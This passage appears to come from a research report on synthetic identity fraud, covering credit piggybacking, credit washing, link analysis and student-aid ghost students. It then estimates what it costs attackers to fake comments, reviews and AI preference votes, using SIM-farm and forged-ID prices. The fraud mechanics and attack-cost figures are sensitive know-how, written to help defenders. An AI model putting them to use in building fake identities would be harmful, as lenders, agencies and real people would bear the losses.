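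Avery and colleagues later measured how much predictive power credit scores would lose by ignoring authorized-user accounts. They rebuilt the Federal Reserve's scoring model without these accounts and compared how well the two versions predicted who would fall at least 90 days behind on a newly opened account. One standard measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap, at any cutoff score, between the share of bad borrowers who score below the cutoff and the share of good borrowers who do. A model that separated the two groups perfectly would get 100. The model scored 57.1 with authorized-user accounts and 57.0 without them.

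Dropping the accounts would therefore have barely reduced the accuracy of lenders' predictions across the whole population. The average person had 14 accounts of their own and fewer than one as an authorized user, so the borrowed accounts added little information. They mattered more for people with thin files. Authorized users with no more than two accounts of their own lost an average of 5.2 points out of 100 under the rebuilt model, compared with 0.3 points for authorized users in general. The borrowed accounts also improved predictions more for people with thin files than for most others. Fraudsters benefit from borrowing a stranger's record because a relative's record is useful evidence about a young person who has none yet.

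The study also bears on the legal objection, because it shows that by 2003, when the data were collected, wives as a group no longer depended on the rule the Federal Reserve had written for them. About 54% of married women were authorized users, compared with 43% of married men, but the two groups had practically the same number of accounts of their own. No demographic group's average score fell by more than one point when the model excluded authorized-user accounts. Some individual wives surely still depended on the rule, and lenders had to follow it regardless.

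VantageScore, a rival to FICO, already excluded authorized-user accounts. The legal duty to consider a spouse's accounts falls on lenders rather than scoring companies, so a lender using such a score may have to consider them some other way.

It is unclear how well Fair Isaac's compromise works. The company's announcement did not explain how the method distinguishes a rented account from a shared one, and the method protects only lenders that use FICO 08 or a later version. Some evidence comes from a Federal Trade Commission case against RCA Credit Services, which promised customers scores in the 700s through piggybacking. Duque-Ribeiro's *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization* describes simulations that a Fair Isaac scientist presented at the trial. Adding clean, established accounts to low-scoring files rarely raised their scores into the 700s quickly, and the court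 ruled against RCA.

These simulations covered customers with poor credit, who Avery and colleagues found gain little from borrowed history. They do not show how much a fake person with a nearly empty file can still gain. Avery and colleagues also did not test a middle course, such as counting these accounts differently from a person's own. One option is to count an account's history only from the day the user joined it. A stranger who joined last month would get one month of history, while a wife who joined twenty years ago would keep all twenty years. Lenders would have to report the joining date to the bureaus, and a patient fraudster could still build up history by waiting.

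### Looking for links between applicants

Traditional fraud models were designed to catch thieves who have to take the money before a victim notices, so they plausibly missed most synthetic applicants, even if ID Analytics' figure of 85% to 95% is uncertain. Meeting applicants in person was not a reliable defense either. ID Analytics found that only about half of synthetic identities applied through digital channels, so many fraudsters must have passed a bank's in-person checks.

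In 2020 the Federal Reserve advised lenders to look beyond an applicant's name, birth date, address and Social Security number, and check whether the details made sense together. Its example of a suspicious applicant is a 50-year-old whose email address is six months old and who has no active account more than five years old. A real person can fit this description, perhaps after a divorce or a move from abroad, so the Federal Reserve recommended relying on several signs rather than one.

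In link analysis, a lender compares applicants to look for signs of fraud that no single application would show. Software connects any two people who share a detail such as a phone number, mailing address, device, internet address or card account, and then examines the groups that form. Suppose Ann and Ben gave the same phone number, Ben and Cal gave the same mailing address, and Cal and Dee are authorized users on the same card. Ann and Dee share no details, but the software puts all four in one group. If Dee then borrows to the limit and disappears, the lender can review the other three before they do the same.

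This technique exploits identity amortization, because fake people who share phones, addresses or devices can be linked to each other. If lenders had treated every shared address as suspicious, the ring charged in 2013 would have needed about 5,200 addresses beyond its 1,800, but lenders would also have flagged most families. Students in a dormitory share an internet connection, and immigrants who live with relatives may share an address and a phone. Lenders must therefore give more weight to unusual combinations, such as four unrelated people who share both a phone and a card account.

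Link analysis also depends on someone recognizing the first fake person. A lender that records a bust-out as an ordinary unpaid debt has no reason to search for Dee's associates. The lender also has to act quickly, because a fake person who busts out on one account is likely to do so on others at the same bank at about the same time, and the bank's card and car loan departments may not share information.

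A single lender sees only a fraction of a ring's activity. One company interviewed by the Federal Reserve looked for links across hundreds of financial institutions. But many institutions were reluctant to share data with one another. A federal law protects banks that exchange information about money laundering and terrorism, but some were unsure which fraud information it covered, and they also worried about privacy rules and competitors.

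The best result in the Federal Reserve's paper comes from a credit union whose machine-learning tool flagged about 85% of applications from synthetic identities in early tests. This suggests that software designed for the task can do much better than the older models. But the paper does not give the number of genuine applicants the tool flagged, and a tool can catch more synthetic identities simply by flagging more applicants. It is also unclear how the credit union knew which applications were synthetic.

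Detection software learns from past cases labelled as fraud, so the lack of a common definition limited the software as well. If one bank records a vanished borrower as a fraudster and another records one as a bad debt, software trained on both banks' data learns from contradictory examples. The definition the industry adopted in April 2021 made consistent labels possible, but a bank cannot use it to determine which of its vanished borrowers were real.

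Fraudsters have also learned to erase the evidence that detection relies on. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission stopped requiring identity theft victims to provide a police report when they dispute a debt. According to the Federal Reserve, a lender then has four days to respond to a dispute, and if it misses the deadline, the credit bureau must delete the debt from the person's file. Fraudsters flooded the bureaus with false disputes, hoping lenders would miss the deadline. This practice, known as credit washing, lets a fake person who has already busted out return with a clean record and do it again. Reversing the 2017 change would hurt the real victims it helped.

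In October 2026 TransUnion launched risk scores for synthetic identity fraud and credit washing. *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the scores are meant to help lenders detect fraud and explain adverse credit decisions under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit files. The explanations could help real people, because a rejected applicant who knows that the lender suspected fraud can dispute that specific suspicion. The launch does not show how many fake people the scores catch or how many real people they flag.

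### Identity checks for student aid

Colleges faced a similar problem without credit files. A "ghost student" is a fake or impersonated student whom a fraudster enrolls, usually in online classes, to collect financial aid. Community colleges are attractive targets because they admit nearly everyone who applies, and their low tuition leaves more of a grant to pay out to the student.

California's community colleges reported 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, which led to about 223,000 suspected fake enrollments. The colleges lost at least $11.1 million in aid that they could not recover. These figures imply that they stopped more than four in five of the fraudulent applications before enrollment. The unrecovered aid is only about $50 per suspected fake enrollment, so most fake students probably received no aid or had it recovered. They still filled places in classes that real students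 needed.

In June 2025 the US Department of Education announced that some first-time applicants for federal aid would have to show a valid government photo ID, in person or on a live video call. It expected the rule to affect about 125,000 students that summer, and planned a permanent screening system for the fall. The check stops a fraudster who has only a list of stolen names and numbers, and it limits how many ghost students one person can present in a day. It will miss a good forgery, and fraudsters can use the face and voice filters that DiResta describes on the video call. They can also pay real people to enroll and hand over the aid money.

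The department said in December 2025 that it had prevented $1 billion in student aid fraud that year. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the blocked applicants were fake and how much each would have received. In the department's records, a real student who gave up for lack of a valid ID could look the same as a ghost student who never appeared for the call.

### Losses, and signs of a move to real identities

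The available loss figures do not show whether any of these measures reduced synthetic identity fraud nationally. Auriemma estimated the 2016 loss at $6 billion. In 2022 the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston cited a study that put the 2020 loss at $20 billion. The two estimates may not have counted the same things, so the growth they imply, about 35% a year, may not be accurate.

In 2021 financial institutions filed about 3,000 reports of suspicious activity involving synthetic identities, worth $182 million in total, according to Treasury Department figures that GAO cites. That is less than 1% of the $20 billion estimated for 2020. Both figures could be roughly right if institutions recognize very few synthetic identities and record most of the losses as bad debts. In that case, the official count could rise as lenders got better at detecting the fraud, even if the fraud itself was shrinking.

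SentiLink estimated that 0.3% to 0.6% of new accounts were synthetic, but thought the share might be as high as 2.7% at some institutions. Coalesce, an AI company, estimated that synthetic identities made up less than 1% of loans but slightly more than 20% of losses, and that each cost 4.6 times as much as a typical credit loss. These figures imply about 18 ordinary defaults for every synthetic one. If 0.3% of loans are synthetic and all of them default, about 5.5% of loans must default for ordinary reasons, which is believable for a lender that accepts risky borrowers. If 1% are synthetic, the ordinary default rate must exceed 18%, which few lenders could survive for long. Coalesce's figures are therefore more credible if the synthetic share is well below 1%. Both companies sell fraud detection and drew their data from smaller institutions, so their estimates may not describe the industry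 as a whole.

None of these estimates is recent enough to show what happened after lenders gained general access to eCBSV in 2022. A useful study would track the same lenders over several years, use the same definition of synthetic identity fraud throughout, and compare lenders that checked every applicant with SSA to those that checked only a few.

Even a clear fall in synthetic identity fraud could mean that fraudsters had changed their methods. Experts interviewed by the Federal Reserve in 2020 expected better checks to push fraudsters back toward conventional identity theft, in which they combine a real person's name, birth date and Social Security number with their own phone number and address. The name, birth date and number would match SSA's records, so the identity would pass its check. The department that runs student aid described its own fraud problem largely as one of stolen identities,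 which fits this prediction. But student aid fraud never depended on building a credit history, so it does not show that credit card fraudsters have switched.

If fraudsters did switch to using real people's identities, lenders and the public would still have gained something. A real person may notice an unfamiliar account and complain, which gives the fraudster less time to raise credit limits before a bust-out. But this gain comes at the expense of adult victims, who have to dispute debts that the bank would have been left with if the borrower were fake.

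### The burden on people with thin files

Many of the signs lenders associate with synthetic identities also fit recent immigrants and young adults. The Federal Reserve's list includes a credit file too short for the applicant's age, a Social Security number issued after 2011, and credit built through an authorized-user account or a secured card, which requires a deposit. A 40-year-old engineer who moved to the United States last year could show all these signs. The Federal Reserve warned that relying on any one of them could disadvantage legitimate customers such as recent immigrants.

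The date a Social Security number was issued will also become less informative. SSA has assigned numbers at random since June 2011, and the first Americans to receive these numbers at birth will turn 18 in mid-2029. From then on, nearly every new adult will have a randomly assigned number, which lenders have treated as a warning.

Checks against official records create different problems. They may fail to match a customer who applies as Bob when the records show Robert, and the Federal Reserve's experts said that such errors can be hard for consumers to correct. The errors are probably more common for people who have changed their names or whose names have more than one English spelling. The high price of eCBSV may concentrate the errors further if it leads lenders to save the service for applicants they consider risky. Lenders would then check people with thin files more often than established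 borrowers, and mistakenly refuse them more often, even if SSA's matching were equally accurate for everyone.

Lenders can reduce this harm by treating a warning as a reason to ask for more evidence. The procedure the Federal Reserve outlined in 2020 puts another identity check between link analysis and the credit decision, so a flagged applicant has a chance to show that they are real. Since 2025 lenders have also known which item failed to match SSA's records, which should help them decide what evidence to request. But SSA forbids them to tell the applicant which item it was, so an honest person whose birth date SSA recorded wrongly may have to guess what needs correcting.

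## Which lessons from credit carry over to votes, reviews and ratings

Synthetic identity fraud worked because lenders treated a credit file as proof that a person existed, even though a rejected application was enough to create a file. Websites make the same mistake when they assume a five-year-old account belongs to a real person, as do readers who assume 10,000 comments came from 10,000 people. This shared mistake is the best argument for applying the lessons of credit elsewhere. But a remedy that suits lenders may fail for public comments, online reputation or preference data (the human judgements about AI outputs that developers use to train or rank models).

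| Feature | Credit | Public comments | Online reputation | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does merely applying create a record? | Yes, even if the lender refuses | Yes, and it usually adds to the count | Yes, signing up starts the account's age | Yes, and on an open site the first vote may count |
| Can someone borrow or buy a history? | Yes, by piggybacking | They rarely need one, but can use a real person's name | Yes, by buying an established account | Yes, by buying or renting a rater's account |
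| Does anyone check those who report the history? | Bureaus screen lenders | No, submitters describe themselves | Platforms record dates, but unchecked users supply endorsements | Contractors may screen paid raters; open sites know little about visitors |
| Does a later event expose the fake? | Often, when a loan goes unpaid | Only if a real person complains | Sometimes, if buyers feel misled | Rarely |
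| Who bears the loss? | Mostly the lender | Genuine commenters and the public | Buyers and honest sellers | A developer training on the data, or the readers of a ranking |
| Is there an authoritative register? | Yes, at the Social Security Administration | No list of everyone entitled to comment | No | Payroll records for paid raters only |
| How much checking do law and custom allow? | A great deal, with consent | Little, since agencies accept anonymous comments | It varies, and many sites allow pseudonyms | A great deal for paid raters, little for visitors |

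The last column often has two answers because developers pay some raters, while others are visitors to public websites who compare two models' responses.

### Who writes the record

A fake borrower gains almost nothing from a first application, so the fraudster has to cultivate the identity for months. That gives lenders time to link it to others and close its accounts. A fake commenter achieves its whole purpose with one submission, so any check has to happen before somebody relies on the total. Methods that look for repeated behavior are of little use against it. For example, the method in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) ranks accounts by how they recur in suspicious results, and may fail against one-off attacks and disposable identities.

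Online reputation is closer to credit, because an established account has more influence than a new one, so attackers can gain by acquiring somebody else's. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of repurposed YouTube accounts, cites earlier research on Twitter accounts that changed their profiles and purpose but kept their followers. In credit piggybacking, a cardholder can lend one account's history to several fake people while keeping the account, whereas a social media account normally passes to one buyer at a time. The buyer also acquires a past that may not fit the account's new behavior. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, suggests looking for this kind of mismatch when an attacker may be using a stolen account.

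Credit bureaus also check the companies that report to them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2012) reported that bureaus typically required a new company to report at least 100 to 200 active accounts a month, and checked its headquarters, phone number, website and business license. Complaints, odd data or a change of owner could prompt another inspection, and at least one bureau reinspected new companies after six months. This was manageable because only about 10,000 companies reported to the bureaus, and the largest 100 supplied 76% of the entries.

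The ring charged in 2013 still reported backdated accounts through sham companies, and its 7,000 fake people could easily have supplied the minimum number of customers. A platform is in a weaker position than a bureau because it cannot inspect every user who follows or recommends somebody, so it should trust its own log of an account's activity more than endorsements from other accounts, which an attacker can create.

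### Learning from fakes that nobody exposes

Detection software needs labelled cases to learn from. In card payments, the labels usually come from chargebacks, in which a cardholder asks to reverse a payment. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) puts their typical delay at nearly a month. Some cardholders never notice a fraud, and some chargebacks have causes other than fraud. Labels for synthetic identities are worse, since lenders often record a fake borrower who disappears as an ordinary bad debt. Still, lenders can use defaults to identify which accounts to investigate.

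Unlike a loan, a comment submitted to an agency has no due date, so once the agency has counted it, nothing may ever happen to reveal whether its author exists. The same is true of a vote for one AI model's answer, and of a fake review that praises a decent product. Even where people can challenge a claim, they may be unable to settle it. In simulations of a reputation system for scientific publishing, Prost found that criticism was rarely settled, because the necessary evidence was seldom available.

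Researchers have tried several substitutes for labels. Some use reviews a platform has already removed, but software trained on these learns to imitate the platform's filter and cannot show what the filter misses. Others ask people to write fake reviews in a laboratory, but these may not resemble the ones sellers buy. For *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), He, Hollenbeck and colleagues sent research assistants into Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. The team identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews and compared them with 2,714 competing products.

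The researchers used these labels to test different clues. A model that used only the text of the reviews found 56% of the products with bought reviews, while one that used only the pattern of shared reviewers found 80%, because sellers drew on the same limited pool of people. The shared-reviewer model also flagged 16% of the competing products, compared with 7% for the text model. These flags were counted as errors, but some of those sellers may have bought reviews without the researchers seeing it.

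Another approach is to reduce the number of labels needed. In *FISSION*, Yang, Nieweglowski and Yaish (2026) split each account's history into several periods and trained software to recognize periods that came from the same account. This step needs no labels because the researchers already know which periods belong together. They then used a smaller labelled sample to train the software to recognize patterns of behavior that suggest abuse.

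The test covered 3.3 million Wikipedia accounts, of which investigations had identified 132,890 as sockpuppets, the site's term for extra accounts used deceptively. The method was 98.7% accurate, but labelling every account genuine would have been 96% accurate. The published rates imply that the method missed about 34,000 of the known sockpuppets and flagged about 9,700 accounts that the data classed as genuine. Some of those 9,700 may be sockpuppets that nobody has investigated, and the test cannot distinguish them from honest editors. The method therefore reduces the need for labels but does not solve the problem of judging its results.

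### When an account's age is evidence

An account's age is informative only if a trustworthy party recorded the opening date when the account was opened. Credit bureaus relied on lenders for that date, but a social media platform can record it itself. On X, an account's ID number, which the owner cannot edit, can reveal when the account was created.

*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) used these numbers to study coordinated Chinese-language accounts on Japanese-language X. The coordinated accounts had a median age of 237 days, compared with 824 days for general Chinese users. A one-year minimum would have excluded at least half of the coordinated accounts, along with every genuine user who had joined within the year. The result shows that account age can identify crude operations, but it is weaker evidence about careful ones, which are harder for researchers to find and may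 use older accounts.

Katyal's data suggest that some bots are much older. Among 2,432 Twitter accounts, the bots averaged 1,429 days old at the start of 2018, or almost four years, and the human accounts averaged 2,420 days. A model that used account histories and profile details, but no text, ranked a randomly chosen bot as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human 97.7% of the time. A text-only model did so 83% of the time, and it did worse when Katyal rewrote the bots' posts to look more human.

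This is a good reason to prefer history to text, but the size of the gap is doubtful. Reviewers labelled the accounts by looking at their profiles, so the first model may have partly learned to reproduce the reviewers' assumptions. The human accounts were also unusual, since 46% had a verified badge, compared with 1% of the bots. An ordinary new user has no badge and few followers, and could look more like the bots in this collection than like the humans.

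An account's age, even if accurately recorded, is weak evidence if the account has changed hands or if waiting is free. If 1,000 accounts each cost a dollar a month, aging them for a year costs $12,000. Cultivating fake borrowers had similar costs, because each one needed purchases, repayments and somewhere to receive mail. According to Prost, limits on how often each account may act are also effective only if identities cost something. A limit of one vote a day does little to stop someone who can open another account for free.

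However, aging accounts together can expose them. The coordinated accounts on X were created at around the same time, so a defender can look for groups with similar creation dates, even when every account is old enough to pass an age check. An attacker can avoid this by opening a few accounts each week, but has to start earlier and keep doing it.

### Who bears the loss

Lenders bear most of the cost of synthetic identities, so they have reason to pay for checks, but only to prevent their own losses. A child whose Social Security number a fraudster has used may face years of trouble at no cost to the lender. This may help explain why bureaus could go on presuming that the first user of a number was its owner.

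In most other systems, the operator loses little when the count is wrong. An agency that receives a fake comment loses some processing time, while genuine commenters lose influence. A marketplace may collect its commission on a sale that a fake review produced, although it will eventually suffer if buyers stop trusting reviews. With preference data, who bears the loss depends on how the data is used. A developer that trains a model on corrupted ratings damages its own product, so it has reason to check them. If a developer cheats in a public ranking, it harms its rivals and readers who choose the wrong model. Where the operator does not bear the loss, a legal duty or an outside audit may have to give it a reason to check.

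The harm done by wrongly rejecting a real person matters too. A lender that refuses a good borrower loses some interest, and the borrower can apply elsewhere. Someone whose comment an agency discards usually has no other docket to submit it to. An agency that copied lenders' suspicion of people with short histories could silence newcomers without noticing any harm to itself.

The most serious objection to the analogy is that an electorate cannot put a price on fraud the way a lender can. If 0.3% of a lender's new accounts are fake and each costs $15,000, the loss averages $45 per new account. The lender can add this to its interest rates and reject any check that costs more than it saves. If 0.3% of 100,000 votes are fake, the harm depends on the margin, which nobody knows in advance. When the genuine votes split 49,950 to 49,750, 300 fake votes for the losing side reverse the result, but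 when they split 60,000 to 39,700, the same 300 don't change it. A lender can recover its losses by charging every borrower slightly more, but an electorate has no similar way to make up for a wrong result.

An election should not copy a lender's tolerance for fraud, because it cannot write off fraudulent votes as a lender writes off bad loans. This difference matters less for a product with a thousand reviews, where three fakes would barely move the average rating. It also matters less in American rulemaking, where agencies must consider the content of a comment rather than who sent it. The lesson from credit that a record does not prove a person exists still applies to elections, which have even more reason than lenders to follow it.

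### Registers, confirmation and anonymous speech

A register of everyone entitled to take part exposes invented people but not impersonation. Elections have voter rolls, but most websites have no such register and often rely on identity checks that others have made. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the examples of a phone number or credit card number that the holder obtained through an identity check. Such a check is only as reliable as the phone company's or bank's procedure, and it cannot show that the holder wrote a particular comment.

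To find out whether a comment came from the person named on it, somebody has to ask that person. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States recommended that agencies let people report comments falsely submitted in their names, even after the comment deadline. But only people who notice a false comment can report it. For *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), GAO surveyed people whose email addresses appeared on comments to ten federal agencies between 2013 and 2017. Depending on the agency, an estimated 48% to 87% confirmed that they had sent the comment, and 5% to 30% said they had not.

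The survey could not reach everyone, since most comments at eight of the agencies had no email address. It also relied on addresses supplied by the submitters, so it shared the weakness of New Mexico's confirmation messages, and the denials are mainly evidence of impersonation. A stronger test would be to write to a random sample of commenters at addresses that an independent body already held. People who had recently moved might never receive the letter, but the replies would also provide some of the labels that detection software lacks.

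Asking people to confirm what was submitted in their names and checking those names against a register can each catch fakes that the other misses. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation that found comments in the names of dead people. The dead can't complain or answer a survey, but checking the names against a register of deaths would expose the comments as fake.

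How far an agency should go in verifying commenters depends on what it wants to know. Federal law does not require commenters to identify themselves, and GAO reported in 2020 that all the agencies it had selected for review accepted anonymous comments. In a survey that DiResta conducted with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, only about a quarter of respondents were willing to use digital credentials on social media, compared with more than three-quarters when dealing with medical or financial services.

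People have reason to worry that an identity check will spread beyond its original purpose. The Social Security number did, although DiResta points out that the cards were once marked as not for identification. In 1943 the president ordered federal agencies to use the number in new systems that needed to identify people. A register of verified commenters could become a list of an agency's critics.

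An agency can limit this danger by reading comments even from people it doesn't count. For example, a factory worker who reports illegal dumping may be safer if nobody knows who sent the evidence. The agency can still examine that evidence and investigate without including the worker in a published total of verified people.

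## Estimating the cost of an attack and the number of fakes already present

How much protection a count needs depends on what it would cost an attacker to change the result with fake identities, and on how many fakes the count already contains. Its operator can estimate both before choosing a defense. Without these estimates, the operator may pay for a check that adds only $100 to the cost of a $4,000 attack, or remove thousands of real people along with about as many fakes.

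### How many identities an attack needs

An attacker needs one more fake vote than the margin to reverse a majority vote. To account for a share *τ* of all participants when *N* are genuine, an attacker needs *τN*/(1 − *τ*) fake identities. If 10,000 genuine people comment on a proposal, an attacker needs 10,000 fake commenters to account for half of the total and 90,000 to account for nine-tenths.

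These figures are minimums, because an attacker who doesn't know the margin in advance will want a surplus and must also allow for the fakes that the operator finds. If the operator removes four fakes in five, the attacker has to start with five for every one that needs to survive. That ratio is an average, since fakes made in one batch may share a flaw and all fail, or share none and all pass.

An attack is profitable if the expected gain exceeds the cost. A seller who earns $10 on each sale recovers the cost of a $4,000 attack after 400 extra sales. For a company that wants a permit for a large data center, $4,000 would be a negligible expense, and any fee high enough to deter it would be more than ordinary commenters would tolerate. When that much is at stake, the cost estimate is mainly useful for identifying which attackers the operator will have to stop by other means.

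### When identities share a resource

Many sites try to make accounts expensive by requiring something that costs money, such as a phone number. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) models such a resource as costing *K* and supporting up to *m* accounts. Each account also has its own cost *c*, such as the price of getting a CAPTCHA solved. Someone with one account pays *K* + *c*, but an attacker's cost per account falls towards *K*/*m* + *c* as they put more accounts on each resource.

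Suppose a phone number costs $0.50 and serves five accounts (*m* = 5), and each account costs a further $0.10. An operator who assumes that every account needs its own number would expect 20,000 fake accounts to cost $12,000. But the attacker needs only 4,000 numbers, which cost $2,000, and spends another $2,000 on the accounts, for a total of $4,000. The operator's estimate is three times the actual cost, and it would approach five times if the accounts' own costs were negligible. An attacker who already owns numbers that can serve more accounts pays only $0.10 for each additional account.

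The operator could respond by raising one of the costs or by limiting how many accounts may share a number:

| Change | Cost to a person with one account | Cost of 20,000 fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.60 | $4,000 |
| Each number costs $0.50 more | $1.10 | $6,000 |
| Each account costs $0.10 more | $0.70 | $6,000 |
| At most two accounts per number | $0.60 | $7,000 |
| One account per number | $0.60 | $12,000 |

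Raising the price of phone numbers is a poor remedy here, because an honest user pays the whole increase while an attacker who shares each number among five accounts pays a fifth of it per account. Limiting how many accounts can share a number doesn't affect a person with one account, but it does burden a family with one phone or someone who keeps separate accounts for work and home. It also requires the operator to record which accounts use which number.

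The cap can be higher than one. Maleki and colleagues applied their model to prices from a 2014 study of phone-verified Google accounts. A verification code for one account cost $0.14, a SIM card cost $0.14 to $0.42, and each account's own costs were about half a cent. They assumed that a SIM card could serve five accounts, because 58% of abusive accounts in the 2014 study were in clusters of five or more on one phone. Under that assumption, pricing a separate code for every account overestimated the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

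At the higher SIM price, one card costs as much as three codes. A limit of three accounts per number therefore removes the whole advantage of sharing, and honest users pay no more than before. At the lower price, only a limit of one would remove it. Raising each account's own cost until the estimate was only 1.2 times too high would instead have increased the honest user's cost from about $0.15 to $0.34.

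The prices are old, and the assumed five accounts per card is a lower bound on what the earlier study observed, but the market at the time fits the model. The cheapest verified accounts sold for $0.085, less than the $0.146 it would have cost to make an account with its own code. Sellers could offer that price only if they shared numbers across accounts or had found a cheaper source of them.

Maleki and colleagues also studied a real change to such a limit, made by Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses by passing their traffic through volunteers' servers, called relays. Tor limits how many relays may share one address, so that nobody can cheaply run a large part of the network. In 2023 it raised the limit from two to four and then to eight. Some relays also serve as directories for hidden websites, and each counts equally in that role whatever its capacity. There were 2,814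 of these before the change, so an attacker who wanted a quarter of the total needed to add 938. Those relays required 469 addresses under the old limit and 118 under the new one.

The attacker's saving depends on how much an address costs relative to running a relay, and nobody has documented that ratio. If the two cost the same, the higher limit cut the cost of the attack by 25%. If an address cost 20 times as much as running a relay, the higher limit cut the cost by 68%. Over the whole range that Maleki and colleagues considered, the saving was between 8% and 72%. These figures are calculated, and the study did not establish that anyone exploited the change.

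Tor also grew, which made a fixed share of it more expensive to attack. By late August 2023 it had more than 4,300 of these relays. If an address and a relay cost the same, a quarter of the network cost 16% more in August than it had in February under the stricter cap. If an address cost five times as much as a relay, a quarter was still 28% cheaper in August. An operator who relaxes a cap should therefore repeat the calculation as participation changes.

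Sharing numbers also exposes an attacker to link analysis. A cautious attacker may pay for more numbers instead, so an undetected attack probably costs between the shared and the unshared price.

### What fake accounts sell for

An operator can also look up what fake accounts cost. Most large platforms text a code to a new user's phone to confirm that a person is registering. SIM farms use thousands of SIM cards or virtual phone numbers to receive these codes, then sell them. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the prices of these codes for more than 500 platforms in nearly every country, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) summarizes its data for the year to July 2025.

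One verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID. It cost $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The global average by platform was $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.12 for Amazon, but $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

Maleki and colleagues put the American and British code prices into their model, keeping the old SIM prices, and found that a cost estimate that assumes phone numbers aren't shared would be 1.2 to 4.3 times too high. Sharing may save attackers even more than this, because the model covers one site at a time. According to Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover its price from popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, and most of their income from the other platforms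 is profit. When a small site requires a phone number, attackers of larger sites may therefore have already paid for the SIM card that supplies it.

The cost of an attack depends on the cheapest verification that the site accepts. At the Japanese average, 20,000 verifications would cost $98,600, but an attacker can pay $1,600 for Russian ones if the site accepts them and doesn't show where an account was registered. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts display a phone number, so an influence campaign needs local numbers. In the month before 61 national elections, the price of an account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, while Facebook and Instagram prices showed no such link. The increases probably reflect higher demand, so a platform whose fake accounts become more expensive should not assume that its defenses are working unless the vendors' stock has also shrunk.

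Laws against the vendors can have a similarly local effect. When Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, vendors suspended sales of Russian verifications, but those operating from Russia kept selling verifications for other countries. Britain passed a ban on SIM farms in April 2025, and the Cambridge researchers hope to use the index to evaluate it.

An advertised price also excludes the cost of failed attempts. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. If both charged $0.26 and gave no refunds, a successful verification would cost an average of $1.24 from the first and at most $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Virtual numbers are cheap, but many platforms now block them, and they often carry data identifying them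 as business numbers, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

An attacker's actual bill could easily be several times higher or lower than an estimate based on the averages in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. The index's *Methodology* explains that these averages are weighted by the number of verifications on offer, so vendors with large, cheap stocks pull them down. It also says that some of the vendors examined are suspected of reselling others' stock. It gives the typical price of a verification as around 50 cents, several times the average for most of the large platforms.

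An attacker who needs only a few clicks doesn't have to buy accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index cites research from 2022 and 2023 in which €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A like therefore cost a tenth of a cent, roughly an eightieth of the average price of a verification on the cheapest platform. Vendors can charge so little because they reuse the same accounts for many customers. For a poll open to anyone with an existing account, the price of a single action is thus a better guide to the cost of an attack than the price of an account.

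If a site also requires an identity document, an attacker must usually pay for a separate one for each fake identity, because each document names one person. Software has lowered this cost too. For *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, Cox (2026) interviewed Yuriy Nazarenko, who used to spend up to a week editing a single high-quality image of a fake passport. He then built OnlyFake, a website that filled in templates automatically and later used generative AI, and sold the images for $15 each. *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) reports that customers generated at least about 10,000 documents and could order up to 1,000 at once. Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds, which would equal 80,000 documents at $15 each, so the true total may be far higher.

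At that price, documents for 20,000 fake people would cost $300,000 before any bulk discount, compared with $4,000 for the phone-verified accounts in the earlier example. Honest users who already have an ID pay nothing extra, but they give up some privacy. The requirement raises the attacker's cost this much only if the site accepts each document for just one account. Some forgeries will fail, which raises the cost further.

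Reported prices for complete fake people are much less reliable. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that complete synthetic identities sell for as little as $200 on dark web marketplaces. Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap ‘full identity packs’ undermine biometric security* cites an analysis by AMLTRIX, an anti-money-laundering firm, that found packages with an ID scan, a matching selfie and personal data for as little as $30. The same outlet's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* gives a price of up to $15 for a ready-to-use synthetic identity.

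These sellers are probably offering different products under similar names. A set of images costs much less to produce than an identity with a cultivated credit file. Anyone using the $200 figure should first trace it to the original listings to find out what the buyer receives and whether anyone has tested it. Buying 20,000 identities would cost $300,000 at $15 each but $4 million at $200 each, so an untraced price can determine whether an attack looks affordable.

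### Estimating the share of fakes

A high attack cost does not show that nobody has paid it. To estimate how many fakes are already present, an operator can run a detector over all the accounts and correct the result for the detector's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of fakes that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of genuine accounts that it does not flag. The flagged accounts are a mixture of fakes it caught and real people it flagged by mistake:

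flagged share = sensitivity × fake share + (1 − specificity) × genuine share

Since the fake and genuine shares add up to one, this can be solved for the fake share:

fake share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a detector with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 4% of accounts. The fake share is then 0.02 divided by 0.78, or about 2.6%. For a site with 100,000 accounts, the figures are:

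| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
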